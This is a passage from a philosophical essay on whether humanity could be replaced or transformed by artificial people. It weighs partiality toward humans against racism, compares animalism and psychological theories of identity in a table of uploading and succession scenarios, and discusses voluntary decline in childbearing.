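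Partiality justifies much less once artificial people exist. A father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons while other children go without, but he may not steal another child's medicine for her. Similarly, love of humanity can't justify switching off artificial people or keeping them too poor to live decently so that the planet stays human. Artificial people may also love their own kind and want it to last, which would put both sides in the position of the patriots who share a river.

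Some racists, however, say the same thing. They claim to have nothing against other races and to want only their country's future people to look like them. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that belonging to the same species is no better a basis for partiality than belonging to the same race, since both are biological facts, whereas a mother and son have a life together.

The natural answer is that human beings share not only biology but also a history, jokes, recipes and ways of mourning their dead. These resemble what holds a family together much more than a genome does. But a robot that grew up in a human household would share them too. So the kind of partiality that best withstands the comparison with racism would also extend to some artificial people, though it would still favour human successors over sentient machines with alien values.

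Some people will want human bodies as well. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, discusses Finneron-Burns's proposal to define humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", partly because it may matter to us that human bodies continue to exist. He isn't persuaded, and thinks we need a strong enough reason why this bodily kinship should matter before we base policy choices on it. That is a fair demand to make of a government that wants to ban artificial people, but it seems too strict for a woman who would simply miss babies, since much of what people love in one another is bodily. She can want there to be babies without first proving that human bodies are better than artificial ones.

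### Transformation instead of replacement

Suppose a clinic scans the engineer's brain, destroying her body in the process, and runs an emulation of it on a computer. If she survives as the emulation, and everyone else does the same, humanity will have changed its form without being replaced. But if she dies and the emulation is only a copy of her, then everyone who follows her will also have died, and a world full of emulations will contain none of the people who were scanned.

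Sauchelli connects this question with the debate about what we are. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism. On the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self, which lasts as long as there is enough psychological continuity. Many people think they would go with their brain if surgeons moved it to another body, which supports the psychological approach.

The two theories give different verdicts on what would count as our extinction:

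| What happens | If we are organisms | If we are minds |
|---|---|---|
| Our descendants evolve into a new species that keeps up our culture | We survive only if related species count as us | We survive |
| Everyone's body except the upper brain gradually becomes artificial | We die out | We survive |
| Everyone uploads and no human bodies remain | We die out | We survive, unless minds like ours need living brains |
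| New AIs with minds like ours outlive all human beings | We die out | The new AIs may be "some of us" |

Sauchelli thinks many people who worry about extinction would not regard the first two outcomes as extinction. Nick Bostrom, for example, defines an existential risk partly as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Toby Ord's definition of humanity includes any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Sauchelli suggests that anyone who believes we could survive as uploads shouldn't define our extinction as the end of biological human beings. The psychological approach also implies a danger that is missing from the usual lists. If something broke the causal chains that preserve everyone's memories, we might all cease to exist even though our bodies stayed healthy.

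The phrase "some of us" in the last row of the table can be misleading. A neighbour is one of us in the sense that he is the same kind of being, but if you die tonight and he doesn't, you haven't survived. If AIs can be conscious, new ones might be the same kind of being as we are, and humanity might then continue through them as it does through children. That would be no comfort to the people who had died, and it wouldn't excuse anyone who had killed them.

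The psychological approach also doesn't settle whether the engineer should go to the clinic. Suppose its scanner improves and no longer harms the body. She wakes up on the table while her emulation talks to the staff, and a technician offers to kill the original. She would surely refuse, and the existence of someone with her memories wouldn't make her feel any safer. If that is reasonable, she may wonder why the older scanner, which would have destroyed her body while copying her, was any better. Replacing her brain bit by bit would avoid having two of her at once, but a sceptic will say that she would still die and that her death would just be harder to notice.

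Asking the emulation won't help either, because it will remember going in for the scan and say that the procedure worked whether or not the original person survived. Sauchelli himself doubts that any AI system, at least of the present kind, can be one of us, because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness. He adds that we might still owe them moral consideration, as we do some animals.

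Because the evidence is so poor, people should be free to refuse uploading as well as to choose it. Someone who is certain that she is her body would believe that agreeing to upload meant agreeing to die.

### If people stop having children

Gradual replacement seems the gentlest kind, since nobody dies early. People might stop having children because they prefer the company of artificial friends, or because they think artificial people will make better use of the planet. If everybody alive really wants this, it is hard to see whose rights it violates. But Cohen holds that we have reason to regret destroying a valuable thing even when we replace it with something better, which suggests that there would still be a loss even if the new population were better off.

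But unanimity is very unlikely. If only 1 per cent of eight billion people wanted to go on having children and raised children who wanted the same, there would still be 80 million human beings. Human beings would disappear completely only if somebody stopped these people from having children, or if conditions became so bad for them that they gave up.

Conditions could become that bad without any law against children. Artificial people who worked faster and needed less might outbid human families for land and energy. Even without that pressure, a woman who wanted a baby might find that the maternity ward had closed, the nearest school was three hundred miles away, and her child would have nobody to play with. She would have little choice, even if people had freely chosen every step that led there. Successionists who want the change to be voluntary, as Sutton does, have to make sure that families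 like hers can still afford a home and send their children to school.
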